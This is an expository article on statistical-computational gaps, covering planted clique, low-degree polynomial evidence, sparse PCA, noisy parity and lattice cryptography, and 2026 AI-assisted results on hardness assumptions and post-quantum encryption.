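The simplest fast method is to count each member's links. In a network of a million, an outsider has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500. Belonging to a hidden group of 10,000 adds about 5,000 links, or ten standard deviations. The outsider with the most links is only about five standard deviations above average, so the 10,000 members with the most links are the group. The method fails for a group of 1,000, because belonging to it adds only about 500 links, and around 160,000 outsiders have at least that many extra by chance.

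A spectral method does better by looking at all the links together. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov introduced one for this problem in 1998. In a version that Wein describes, we let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if members $i$ and $j$ have a link, −1 if they do not, and 0 if $i = j$. We then look for a score $x_i$ for each member that makes the following total as large as possible, with the squares of the scores adding up to 1:

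$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

The total is large when members with high scores are mostly linked to each other. Its maximum is the largest eigenvalue of the table $A$, and the best scores form the matching eigenvector. Computers can find both quickly.

If we give each of the $k$ group members a score of $1/\sqrt{k}$ and everyone else zero, the total is $k-1$. In a random network with no hidden group, the best choice of scores gives a total of about $2\sqrt{n}$, or 2,000 for a million members, because of chance patterns in the links. A group of 3,000 has a total of 2,999, so it stands out clearly.

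Somewhat smaller groups can also be detected, because the best scores can combine the group with accidental patterns. For $k$ above $\sqrt{n}$, the largest eigenvalue is about $k + n/k$, which is 2,167 for a group of 1,500. For a group of 1,000 it is 2,000, the same as with no group. With a group of 500, the scores that pick out the group total only 499, while accidental patterns still reach 2,000. The eigenvector then reflects those patterns and contains almost no information about the group.

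### Counting triangles

Many other methods also fail when the hidden group is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, and counting triangles helps to explain why. For each set of three nodes, we give each pair a 1 if it is linked and a −1 if it is not, then multiply the three numbers. The product is always 1 if all three nodes are in the group, and is equally likely to be 1 or −1 for any other three nodes.

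We then add up the products for all trios. With no hidden group, the total averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n^3/6}$. A hidden group raises it by about $k^3/6$. Measured in standard deviations, the increase is

$$\frac{k^3/6}{\sqrt{n^3/6}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^3$$

The same calculation for single links gives $(k/\sqrt{n})^2/\sqrt{2}$. For a million members, the increases are as follows.

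| Group size | Links | Triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3,000 | 6.4 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 71 | 408 |

A pattern with $v$ members gives an increase proportional to $(k/\sqrt{n})^v$, so larger patterns make the group easier to detect when $k$ is above $\sqrt{n}$, but each additional member weakens the signal when $k$ is far below $\sqrt{n}$.

Counts like these are polynomials in the link variables. The degree is the number of links in the pattern, so it is 1 for links and 3 for triangles. Low-degree polynomials, usually meaning degree up to about $\log n$, include good approximations to many spectral methods. For example, one can find the top eigenvector by starting with arbitrary scores and repeatedly multiplying them by the table of links. Each round raises the degree by one, and about $\log n$ rounds are enough if the largest eigenvalue is clearly separated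 from the rest.

Wein reports a proof that low-degree polynomials fail if $k$ grows as $n^a$ with $a$ below 1/2. The presence of a group barely changes the average of any polynomial of degree up to nearly $(\log n)^2$, relative to that polynomial's random variation. Such a polynomial also cannot estimate whether a particular member of the network belongs to the group much better than always answering $k/n$. If $a$ is above 1/2, counting links is enough to detect the group.

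The limit on the degree is close to the best possible. Counting cliques of 40 members would reveal the group, but each such clique contains 780 links, so the count is a polynomial of degree 780 with $10^{192}$ terms.

### Smaller groups at a higher price

A group can be a little smaller than $\sqrt{n}$ and still be found in polynomial time. If we know one member of the group, we can keep only the people linked to that member, which removes about half the outsiders but nobody in the group. An investigator who knew 15 members of a group of 40 could reduce a million outsiders to about 30, and the other 25 members would be easy to pick out.

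Without this prior knowledge, a computer can guess a few members, run a fast method on the people linked to all of them, and repeat until a guess is right. Guessing one more member multiplies the number of attempts by about $\sqrt{n}$ and shrinks the smallest detectable group by about 30%.

Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, made this exchange cheaper in September 2026. They add up the counts of many different patterns. The group contributes to all of them, while the random variation partly cancels. If the number of connected patterns on $v$ labelled members grows as $c^v v!$, the combined increase in standard deviations is about

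$$\left(\sqrt{c}\;\frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^v$$

This grows with $v$ whenever $k$ is above $\sqrt{n/c}$. For patterns without loops, $c$ is about 2.72, so the smallest detectable group in a network of a million nodes has 607 members. The best earlier method with a running time near $n^2$ had the same limit. For patterns of treewidth up to 2, $c$ is about 9.07, which lowers the limit to 332. As with disease networks, low treewidth lets a computer build up the answer from small tables.

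Combining pattern counts with guessed members gives the following times for a million members at a billion steps a second. These times leave out constant factors and slower-growing terms, which could be large.

| Smallest group | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | $n^{2.00}$ | 17 minutes |
| 332 | $n^{2.37}$ | 2 days |
| 215 | $n^{2.79}$ | 2 years |
| 152 | $n^{3.25}$ | 1,000 years |
| 76 | $n^{4.20}$ | 490 million years |

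The running time is polynomial when the group's size is a fixed fraction of $\sqrt{n}$, but the exponent increases by about one each time that fraction halves. A group whose size grows only as $n^{0.49}$ is a shrinking fraction of $\sqrt{n}$, so no fixed exponent is enough.

The time for 332 members depends on how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that an internal OpenAI model produced, includes a multiplication method that takes at most about $n^{2.25}$ steps. This would reduce the two days to about nine hours, again ignoring constants. The collection has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none has "planted clique" in its title.

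### Is the gap real?

Nobody has proved that finding a hidden group much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$ requires more than polynomial time. The evidence that it does comes from decades of failed attempts to do it faster, proofs that particular kinds of method fail, and reductions.

A reduction is a fast procedure that converts one problem into another. Researchers have converted planted clique into sparse principal component analysis, the detection of unusually dense parts of a network, and several other problems. A fast method that closed the gap in one of these would therefore find small planted cliques. Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, cite a 2024 proof that many common formulations of the planted clique conjecture are equivalent, so the exact phrasing matters little. Reductions from planted clique cannot show that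 planted clique itself is hard.

The sum-of-squares method searches for an algebraic proof, of degree at most $d$, that a network contains no clique of size $k$. Raising $d$ makes the method more powerful, but it takes $n^{O(d)}$ steps. A 2019 paper proved that the method fails when $k$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$. Kunisky and Mao note that the proof covers only $k$ smaller than about $n^{1/2 - c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$ for some constant $c$, which leaves out a range just below $\sqrt{n}$. Proving that no clique exists can also be harder than detecting one that does, but Wein notes that the 2019 proof implicitly shows that low-degree polynomials cannot detect the clique either.

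Statistical-query methods can only use averages over many independent samples, and each average may contain a small error. A single network is not a set of independent samples, so researchers study a version with two kinds of members, in which each member of one kind counts as a sample. These methods also fail when the hidden group is smaller than about $\sqrt{n}$. Wein considers them less reliable as a guide to which problems are hard, because on some hidden-solution puzzles they need far more data than the best known fast methods.

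Local search shows why the failure of one kind of method is weak evidence that the problem is hard. It starts with a set of $k$ members and keeps swapping people in and out to increase the number of links between them. The simplest version appears to need groups of about $n^{2/3}$, or 10,000 in a network of a million, while spectral methods can find groups a tenth that size. The failure of several methods is better evidence, but those failures may have the same cause, because low-degree polynomials approximate many of the other methods.

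### When low-degree polynomials mislead

Wein lists dozens of problems in which low-degree polynomials fail at about the same point as the best known fast methods. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if polynomials of degree slightly above $\log n$ cannot detect a hidden structure, then no polynomial-time method can. This low-degree conjecture applies when the data are independent if no structure is present, relabelling the members makes no difference, and a small fraction of the structured data is replaced at random.

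The conditions are meant to exclude known exceptions. Gaussian elimination solves some systems of equations that defeat low-degree polynomials, but it fails with even a little noise. Lattice reduction, an algebraic method that also outperforms low-degree polynomials on some problems, is just as sensitive to noise. It can find a hidden list of 1s and −1s in a random $d$-dimensional subspace of $n$-dimensional space. When $n$ is 10,000, low-degree polynomials need $d$ to be well below $\sqrt{n} = 100$, while lattice reduction works up to $d = 9{,}999$. Wein also describes exceptions with extreme noise, and one in which belief propagation infers the starting label of a process that spreads down a tree.

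In *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (2020), Holmgren and Wein showed that the conjecture was false as Hopkins had stated it. Their counterexample depended on the kind of noise he had specified, and they proposed a simple repair. They also gave an example showing that the symmetry condition was necessary.

In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) then refuted a broader version of the conjecture that also covers methods slower than polynomial time. They hid an error-correcting code in a network. Polynomials of degree almost $n$ cannot detect it, but a decoding method can in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, even with noise and with the members in random order. This left open whether the conjecture held for polynomial-time methods.

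In July 2026, Mao settled that question in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, with help from OpenAI's GPT models. Mao gives each member a hidden list of bits, and a secret formula combines two members' lists to decide whether they have a link. Any small set of links looks exactly like coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot detect the group.

The fast test picks a few members as reference points and records which of them every other member is linked to. It then multiplies entries within each record to make a longer record. In a random network, the longer records are almost always linearly independent (none is a combination of others). With the hidden formula, some are combinations of others, even after a small fraction of the links are randomised. The test takes about $n^2$ steps, in proportion to the number of pairs of members.

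These results only slightly weaken the case that planted clique is hard. Each of the network constructions contains a deliberately built algebraic structure, and nobody has found anything similar in a planted clique. Buhai and colleagues think the failure of low-degree polynomials can still count as evidence of hardness if researchers use it more carefully. But as Wein notes, planted clique does not satisfy the noise condition, because every link in the group is present. So even if a version of the conjecture is true, it might not rule out a brittle algebraic method for finding exact cliques.

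### Which hidden structures are hard to detect

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues extended the comparison to other hidden structures. In their main model, each pair of members has a number instead of a link. The numbers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is zero outside the hidden structure and $\mu$ inside it. The table gives the smallest detectable $\mu$ in a network of a million members, leaving out constants and slower-growing factors.

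| Hidden structure | With unlimited computation | With known fast methods |
|---|---|---|
| One clique of 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 separate cliques of 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A path through 100 members | 1 | 1 |

The clique has a gap because each member belongs to 99 affected pairs. Checking the right set of 100 members combines 4,950 weak signals, but finding that set requires a search. In a path, each member belongs to only one or two affected pairs, so even a complete search can combine only a few signals. With 1,000 cliques, so many pairs are affected that averaging over the whole network reveals them without a search.

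Choi and colleagues also found gaps for cliques in networks whose links join three or more members, and for "thick" paths and cycles, in which members are linked to many near neighbours. They show that their thresholds also apply to several other kinds of data, including ordinary links. The claim that no fast method can do better depends on a version of the low-degree conjecture.

### Using more data to save computation

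More data can make the hidden group much faster to find. Suppose we had 20 snapshots of the million-member network, in which a hidden group of 40 stayed fully connected while all the other links changed at random. Two people who weren't both in the group would be linked in every snapshot with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. If we kept only the links that appeared in all 20 snapshots, each outsider would have about one link left on average, while each group member would have at least 39. A computer could then find the group in seconds, whereas finding it from a single snapshot would require an enormous search.

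Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is a more realistic example. Ordinary PCA finds the direction in which data vary most. In the sparse version, only a few variables contribute to that direction. Suppose researchers measure the activity of $n$ = 10,000 genes in each patient, and a hidden factor makes $k$ = 20 of them vary together. The other genes vary independently with variance 1. The hidden factor adds 1 to the variance along its direction, but this increase is spread evenly over the 20 genes, so each one's variance rises from 1 to 1.05.

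A fast method is to estimate the variance of each gene separately and pick the 20 largest. With $N$ patients, the largest chance error among $n$ estimates is roughly $\sqrt{\ln n / N}$, ignoring constants. The increase of $1/k$ must exceed this, so the method needs about

$$N = k^2 \ln n = 400 \times 9.2 \approx 3{,}700$$

patients. A slower method tests every set of 20 genes for a shared factor. For the right set, the increase is 1 instead of 1/20. There are $4 \times 10^{61}$ sets, which give chance many more opportunities to imitate the factor, and the largest chance error is roughly $\sqrt{k \ln n / N}$. The number of patients needed is therefore only about

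$$N = k \ln n = 20 \times 9.2 \approx 180$$

| Method | Patients needed | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Test every set of 20 genes | 180 | $4 \times 10^{61}$ sets |
| Compare the genes one at a time | 3,700 | 10,000 variances |
| Ordinary PCA | 10,000 | One eigenvector |

Ordinary PCA needs the most patients because it does not use the knowledge that few genes are involved. With only 180 patients, researchers would have enough information to identify the genes but no known practical way to do it. With about 3,500 more, they could identify them in seconds on a laptop.

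The tradeoff can also be gradual. When the number of samples is proportional to $n$ but too small for ordinary PCA, the best known methods for sparse PCA take about $e^{k^2/n}$ steps, according to Wein, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. These methods are fast for $k$ up to about $\sqrt{n}$ and become steadily slower as $k$ grows beyond that. The limits on low-degree polynomials match this running time.

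In the QMR-DT disease network, by contrast, additional positive findings made exact diagnosis slower because each one linked many diseases. In sparse PCA, additional patients provide more observations of the same 20 genes, which reduces the noise until a cruder method can find those genes.

In *Computational and statistical tradeoffs via convex relaxation* (2013), Venkat Chandrasekaran and Michael Jordan proposed a general way to reduce computing time by using more data. They consider estimating a signal from many noisy copies when we know the signal belongs to a certain complicated set. We can average the copies and find the point in the set closest to that average, but this may take too long. Replacing the set with a larger, simpler one that contains it makes the calculation faster. The larger set excludes less of the noise, so we need more copies to reach the same accuracy.

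Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz gave evidence in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) that such an exchange is sometimes unavoidable. They studied learning to sort examples into two classes using a weighted sum of $n$ features, when at most three features of each example are non-zero. For a fixed accuracy, about $n$ examples are enough with unlimited computation, but their fast method needs about $n^2$. With 10,000 features, that is 100 million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

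They also proved that if it is hard to confirm that random 3-SAT puzzles with too many rules have no solution, then no fast method can succeed with only about $n$ examples. The 3-SAT methods known as of October 2026 still take more than polynomial time, so they do not refute this assumption.

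## Recovering a secret from noisy equations, and breaking encryption

Planted clique happens to be hard, but designers of encryption systems deliberately look for hard problems. One of the simplest is recovering a secret from equations about it when some of the equations are wrong.

In learning parity with noise (LPN), the secret is a list of $n$ bits. Each equation lists a random selection of the bits and gives their parity, which is 0 if the selection contains an even number of 1s and 1 if odd. Each parity has a fixed chance of being wrong, called the noise rate, and the wrong ones are not marked. Researchers have based cryptography on this problem since the early 1990s (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, 2026, *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*). In authentication, for example, a door reader and a key card share a secret. The reader requests the parities of random selections of its bits, and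 the card gets some wrong on purpose, so an eavesdropper collects only noisy equations.

### Solving the equations without noise

Suppose the secret has three bits and all the parities are right:

$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0$$

In this arithmetic 1 + 1 = 0, because the sum of two odd numbers is even. Adding the first equation to the third cancels $s_1$ and $s_2$ and leaves $s_3 = 1$. The second equation then gives $s_2 = 0$, and the first gives $s_1 = 1$.

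This procedure is called Gaussian elimination, and with $n$ unknowns it takes about $n^3$ steps. For a 256-bit secret that is 17 million steps, or 0.02 seconds at a billion steps a second. It needs 256 equations, none of which is a combination of the others, and getting them takes about 258 random equations on average. Elimination finds the secret without searching through all $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) possibilities.

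### Why noise ruins elimination

Now suppose the first parity in the example is wrongly given as 0 instead of 1. The same steps give the secret 1, 1, 0 instead of 1, 0, 1. Two of the three bits are wrong, yet this false secret satisfies all three equations, so nothing reveals the mistake.

Longer secrets suffer more because elimination adds many equations together. To see how errors build up, count a correct equation as 1 and a wrong one as −1. With noise rate $\eta$, the average is $1 - 2\eta$. When we add equations, these values multiply, since two errors cancel. The errors are independent, so the averages multiply too, and a sum of $k$ equations is wrong with probability

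$$\frac{1 - (1-2\eta)^k}{2}$$

If one parity in eight is wrong, this gives:

| Equations added together | Chance that the sum is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 21.9% |
| 4 | 34.2% |
| 8 | 45.0% |
| 16 | 49.5% |
| 32 | 49.995% |

With 256 unknowns, Gaussian elimination computes each bit of the secret as the sum of about 128 of the original equations. The result is more likely to be right than wrong by only about one part in $10^{16}$, so it is effectively a coin flip. Because elimination is so sensitive to noise, it counts as an exception to the low-degree evidence for hardness rather than a refutation of it.

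### How many equations determine the secret

A correct parity provides one bit of information about the secret. A parity that may be wrong provides less:

$$1 + \eta\log_2\eta + (1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta)$$

At a noise rate of one in eight, each equation gives 0.456 bits of information about the secret, so a 256-bit secret needs about 560 equations. The right secret contradicts about 70 of them, while a typical wrong secret contradicts about 280. A few of the $10^{77}$ wrong secrets may contradict far fewer by chance, and it takes roughly 560 equations before the right secret contradicts fewer than any of them. With 700 equations, the chance that any wrong secret contradicts as few as the right one is below 1%.

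Testing every secret against 700 equations would take up to $2^{256}$ tries, or $4 \times 10^{60}$ years at a billion tries a second. Guessing which equations are correct is far quicker. We pick 256 of them, solve them by elimination, and check the solution against the rest. If all 256 are correct, the solution contradicts only about an eighth of the others, which confirms it. Finding such a set still takes about 3 billion years.

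Having more equations reduces the time. With only 700, each correct equation we pick leaves a higher proportion of wrong ones among the rest. This hardly matters with 100,000 equations, and the time falls to about 400,000 years. If the secret had 512 bits, the time would be about $2 \times 10^{21}$ years.

A method that Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2003 takes the exchange much further. It looks for pairs of equations that involve the same bits within some block of the secret, so that adding the two cancels the whole block. Ordinary elimination cancels one bit at a time and ends up adding 128 equations. If we divide 256 bits into six blocks, we can cancel five of the blocks by adding only 32 equations. Each sum is then correct about 50.005% of the time, and a vote among billions of sums is reliable. But by a rough calculation, finding enough matching pairs takes about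 50 trillion equations.

| Equations | Method | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 258, all correct | Elimination | 0.02 seconds |
| 700, one in eight wrong | Test every secret | $4 \times 10^{60}$ years |
| 700, one in eight wrong | Guess which are correct | 3 billion years |
| 100,000, one in eight wrong | Guess which are correct | 400,000 years |
| 50 trillion, one in eight wrong | Blum–Kalai–Wasserman | A few days |

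The last row counts handling one equation as one step. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the general running times. Guessing takes $2^{O(\eta n)}$ steps. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman method takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps but needs about that many equations. A later variant needs only slightly more than $n$ equations but takes $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$ steps. So a designer can make the secret harder to recover by limiting how many equations an attacker can collect, even though a few hundred are enough to determine it.

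The trade-off between data and computation is just as steep when each equation involves only a few bits. *Spectral Method attacks Sparse LWE, Sparse LPN and Beyond* (Agrawal, Bagchi and Kumar, 2026) describes a method for telling whether the answers to such equations depend on a secret or are random. The method builds a table with a row for every set of $l$ bits, and it needs fewer equations as $l$ grows. For 1,000 bits and four bits per equation, ignoring constants, $l = 2$ requires about 3.5 million equations and 500,000 rows. Raising $l$ to 10 reduces the equations to 690,000 but increases the rows to $3 \times 10^{23}$.

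### The evidence that LPN is hard

Solving arbitrary noisy equations is NP-hard when there is enough noise, but LPN's equations are random, so this result doesn't directly prove that LPN is hard. LPN becomes easy when noise is rare. If only one parity in 256 were wrong, more than a third of all sets of 256 equations would be free of errors, and a few attempts at elimination would be enough to recover the secret.

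Cryptographers would like a proof that LPN is hard on typical instances if some related problem is hard in the worst case. Until recently, such proofs covered only noise rates very close to one half, where the parities are almost useless. The June 2026 paper from Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues reaches noise rates of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, low enough for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. The proof assumes that nobody can quickly solve either of two decoding problems for some table of equations. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has studied this combined assumption separately, so it is less tested than the assumption that LPN itself is hard.

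The other 2026 paper, on hardness amplification, proves that an attacker who could crack one in a million LPN secrets could also crack almost all secrets of a smaller kind, with both the length and the noise rate divided by a factor $k$. Raising the success rate from one in a million to 99% would require a $k$ of around 1,400, ignoring constants. A 256-bit secret is too short to divide by 1,400, so we can learn something from the theorem about how LPN behaves as secrets grow, but little about any particular system.

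The main reason to trust LPN is therefore that people have attacked it for decades without finding a fast method.

### From parities to deployed encryption

Learning with errors (LWE) uses the same idea with larger numbers. The secret is a list of whole numbers, and each equation gives a weighted sum of them that is off by a small amount. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number called the modulus. Oded Regev introduced the problem in 2005, and most lattice-based encryption depends on it.

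Take a modulus of 100, so that we keep only the last two digits, and a secret of 27 and 64. The owner of the secret publishes these equations:

$$31s_1 + 85s_2 \approx 78, \qquad 58s_1 + 13s_2 \approx 96, \qquad 74s_1 + 46s_2 \approx 43$$

The exact answers are 77, 98 and 42, so the errors are 1, −2 and 1. To send the owner a single bit, someone adds up a random selection of the equations. Adding the first and third gives $5s_1 + 31s_2 \approx 21$. They send this equation unchanged for a 0, or add 50 to the answer for a 1, making it 71. The owner uses the secret to work out that $5 \times 27 + 31 \times 64$ ends in 19. Since 71 is 52 more than 19, and 52 is close to 50, the bit was a 1.

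Anyone could break this toy example by trying all 10,000 pairs of numbers, but deployed systems use hundreds of unknowns. With enough equations, only one secret leaves all the errors small, so the public data determine it. An eavesdropper still needs a practical way to compute it.

Encryption can also deprive an eavesdropper of the evidence needed to infer a message. In a one-time pad, the sender and the receiver share a random list of bits as long as the message. The sender adds the list to the message bit by bit, and neither person uses it again. Every possible message of that length is then equally compatible with what an eavesdropper sees, so no amount of computation helps. But the two people need to share a long secret in advance, which is impractical for someone visiting a website for the first time. The internet therefore depends mostly on secrets that an eavesdropper could work out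 with enough computation.

LWE has an advantage over LPN because Regev proved that a method that solves typical LWE instances would also give a quantum method for certain lattice problems in the worst case. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and an LWE secret corresponds to a grid point close to a given point. The nearest grid point is easy to find by eye in two dimensions, but no known method finds it quickly in several hundred.

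Most deployed systems use structured lattices to save time and space. In a generic LWE system with 512 unknowns and 512 equations, the weights are 262,144 unrelated random numbers. In a structured system, each equation reuses the weights of the one before, shifted by one place within blocks of 256, and the number that wraps around changes sign. All the weights then depend on only 1,024 numbers. This makes encryption much faster, but it gives an attacker a regularity to exploit.

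### Prediction in a world without one-way functions

LPN is a candidate one-way function. Its input is the secret, the selections and the errors, and its output is the list of noisy equations. Computing the output is fast, but working backwards from it is hard. If one-way functions did not exist, LPN and nearly all practical encryption could be broken, and many other inference problems would become much easier.

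In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly at Random* that near-optimal prediction would then be feasible on average. The argument starts from the fact that any process a computer can simulate quickly is a fast function from a string of coin flips to the observations. In a simulation of QMR-DT, for example, the coin flips decide first which diseases a patient has and then which symptoms those diseases cause.

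If no function is one-way, a fast method exists that takes typical observations and finds coin flips that would produce them. A single set of flips is not enough, because it might correspond to a very unlikely explanation. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that the method could draw nearly uniformly at random from all the coin flips that fit. For QMR-DT, this means drawing combinations of diseases in proportion to their posterior probability, without discarding $10^{19}$ simulated patients. To predict the result of a further test, we would continue the simulation from each draw and count how often each result occurs.

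The method can also work when nobody knows which process produced the data. We let the coin flips choose a computer program as well, so that a program $K$ bits long has a prior of about $2^{-K}$. If the predictor uses Bayes' rule, its total shortfall compared with someone who knew the right program from the start is at most about $K$ bits, however many predictions it makes. For a 1,000-bit program and a million predictions, the average shortfall is at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

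Later work made the connection to learning more precise. In *Learning to Impersonate* (2006), Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum considered an eavesdropper who watches two parties that share a secret and tries to pass for one of them. They proved that a fast eavesdropper can always learn to do this if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Their result assumes that the eavesdropper knows how the parties behave, apart from the secret. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima removed that assumption in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) and reduced the amount of data needed.

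These results require every candidate one-way function to fail, since breaking one encryption system would not provide the general method. The functions must also fail at all large input sizes, because otherwise the predictor might work only at some of them. A computer must be able to simulate the process that produces the data in polynomial time. Even then, the predictor works for most data from the process but may fail on rare cases, and it only gets close to the best prediction that the data allow. Its running time is polynomial, but the exponent could be large.

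The converse also holds. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build a generator that stretches a short secret, say 256 bits, into a long sequence. A little more than 256 bits of the sequence normally determine the rest, but no fast method can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. The images that Gupta and colleagues built to defeat posterior sampling use a similar principle.

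So one-way functions exist exactly when some process that is easy to simulate is hard to predict, but this equivalence doesn't identify which processes are hard. A one-way function would make some artificial sequences unpredictable, but would not by itself make diseases or crystals hard to infer. If there were no one-way functions, inference would be computationally feasible in nearly every typical case in medicine, crystallography and image reconstruction, as long as a fast simulation described the case correctly.

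### Hypotheses that AI refuted with little practical effect

Nearly all the evidence for hardness assumptions is that people have tried to find fast methods and failed. AI systems can now make many more attempts, and since October 2026 they have refuted several long-standing assumptions. The size of each improvement matters a great deal.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For $n$ numbers, a simple method sorts the list and takes about $n^2$ steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two of $n$ towns on a map, and the standard method takes about $n^3$ steps. Researchers had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent by any fixed amount. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems, such as measuring how much two tree-shaped structures differ, could not have faster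 methods.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The following table shows how much this reduces running time, ignoring constants.

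| Problem | Saving at a realistic size | Size needed to halve the work |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 1.6% for a billion numbers | $10^{376}$ numbers |
| APSP | 0.7% for a million towns | $10^{602}$ towns |

In practice, the new methods' overhead would outweigh savings this small. Another paper from the same month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), gives a simpler argument, and later work may lower the exponents further.

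In the same month, the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted by a method that is also useless at any size a computer could store. Under each of these hypotheses, the growth of the running time could not be improved even slightly, so a tiny improvement was enough to refute them. Encryption instead requires that no method of breaking it be practical at the key sizes in use. A system could remain secure despite a large improvement in the growth rate if the new method is slow at those sizes, but a modest practical speed-up could break a system that had little security margin.

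### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on research with unreleased Claude models. One describes an attack on the kind of structured lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network provider. It usually works alongside an older system, so an attacker would have to break both.

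The attack requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. Its running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed. Exhaustive search for a planted clique grows in the same way. The best earlier attacks take exponential time, so for large enough $n$ the new one must win. With invented constants, the comparison might look like this:

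| Block size $n$ | Exponential attack, $2^{n/2}$ | New kind of attack, $2^{16(\log_2 n)^2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{1024}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{2048}$ | $2^{2304}$ |
| 65,536 | $2^{32768}$ | $2^{4096}$ |

*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) gives the block sizes in standardised lattice systems as 256, 512 and 1,024, which are much too small for the attack to gain anything. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations, and even they are far beyond practical reach.

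The standards also avoid the range where the attack improves fastest, because they increase security by adding blocks while keeping $n$ at 256. Aaronson, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, points out that the attack's cost grows exponentially with a power of the number of blocks. He thinks the attack's effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve this dependence.

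The other three papers support the security of lattice encryption, particularly with unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. The contrast makes sense because the attack exploits the regularity that makes structured lattices efficient. An attacker can use that regularity as prior knowledge, as crystallographers use the resemblance between proteins.

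A failed attack is only useful evidence if other people hear about it and know how hard the attacker tried. CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems they failed to break, what they tried and how much effort they spent on each. Otherwise, outsiders will hear about the successes and have to guess how many failures there were.

CIRG expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will ever reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. It recommends moving to the new standards anyway, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems they replace. It also recommends using the highest practical security level, combining systems that depend on different mathematics, and making each one easy to replace. Otto (2026) notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that NIST has already chosen a backup called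 HQC. HQC depends on decoding noisy parity equations with a regular structure, so it is related to LPN.

CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. Given Szeider's findings on the underlying 3-SAT method, there is little reason to expect these attacks to matter in practice soon.

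### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

A second discovery may be more serious, but far less about it is public. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA said in its advisory that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that these discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers, which early coverage had connected to the NSA's advice.

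| Question | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company separately, while testing unreleased models |
| When? | "In recent months", with exact dates withheld |
| Where do the weaknesses lie? | In the underlying mathematics, where they have always existed |
| Which systems do they affect? | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet", with no names |
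| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| How do the methods work? | Withheld |
| How urgent is the danger? | Not an immediate threat to the public |

The statement also leaves out how much weaker the affected systems are, an omission Johnson (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the discoveries only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the systems completely. Because the methods are secret, outside cryptographers cannot estimate their cost the way CIRG did for the lattice attack.

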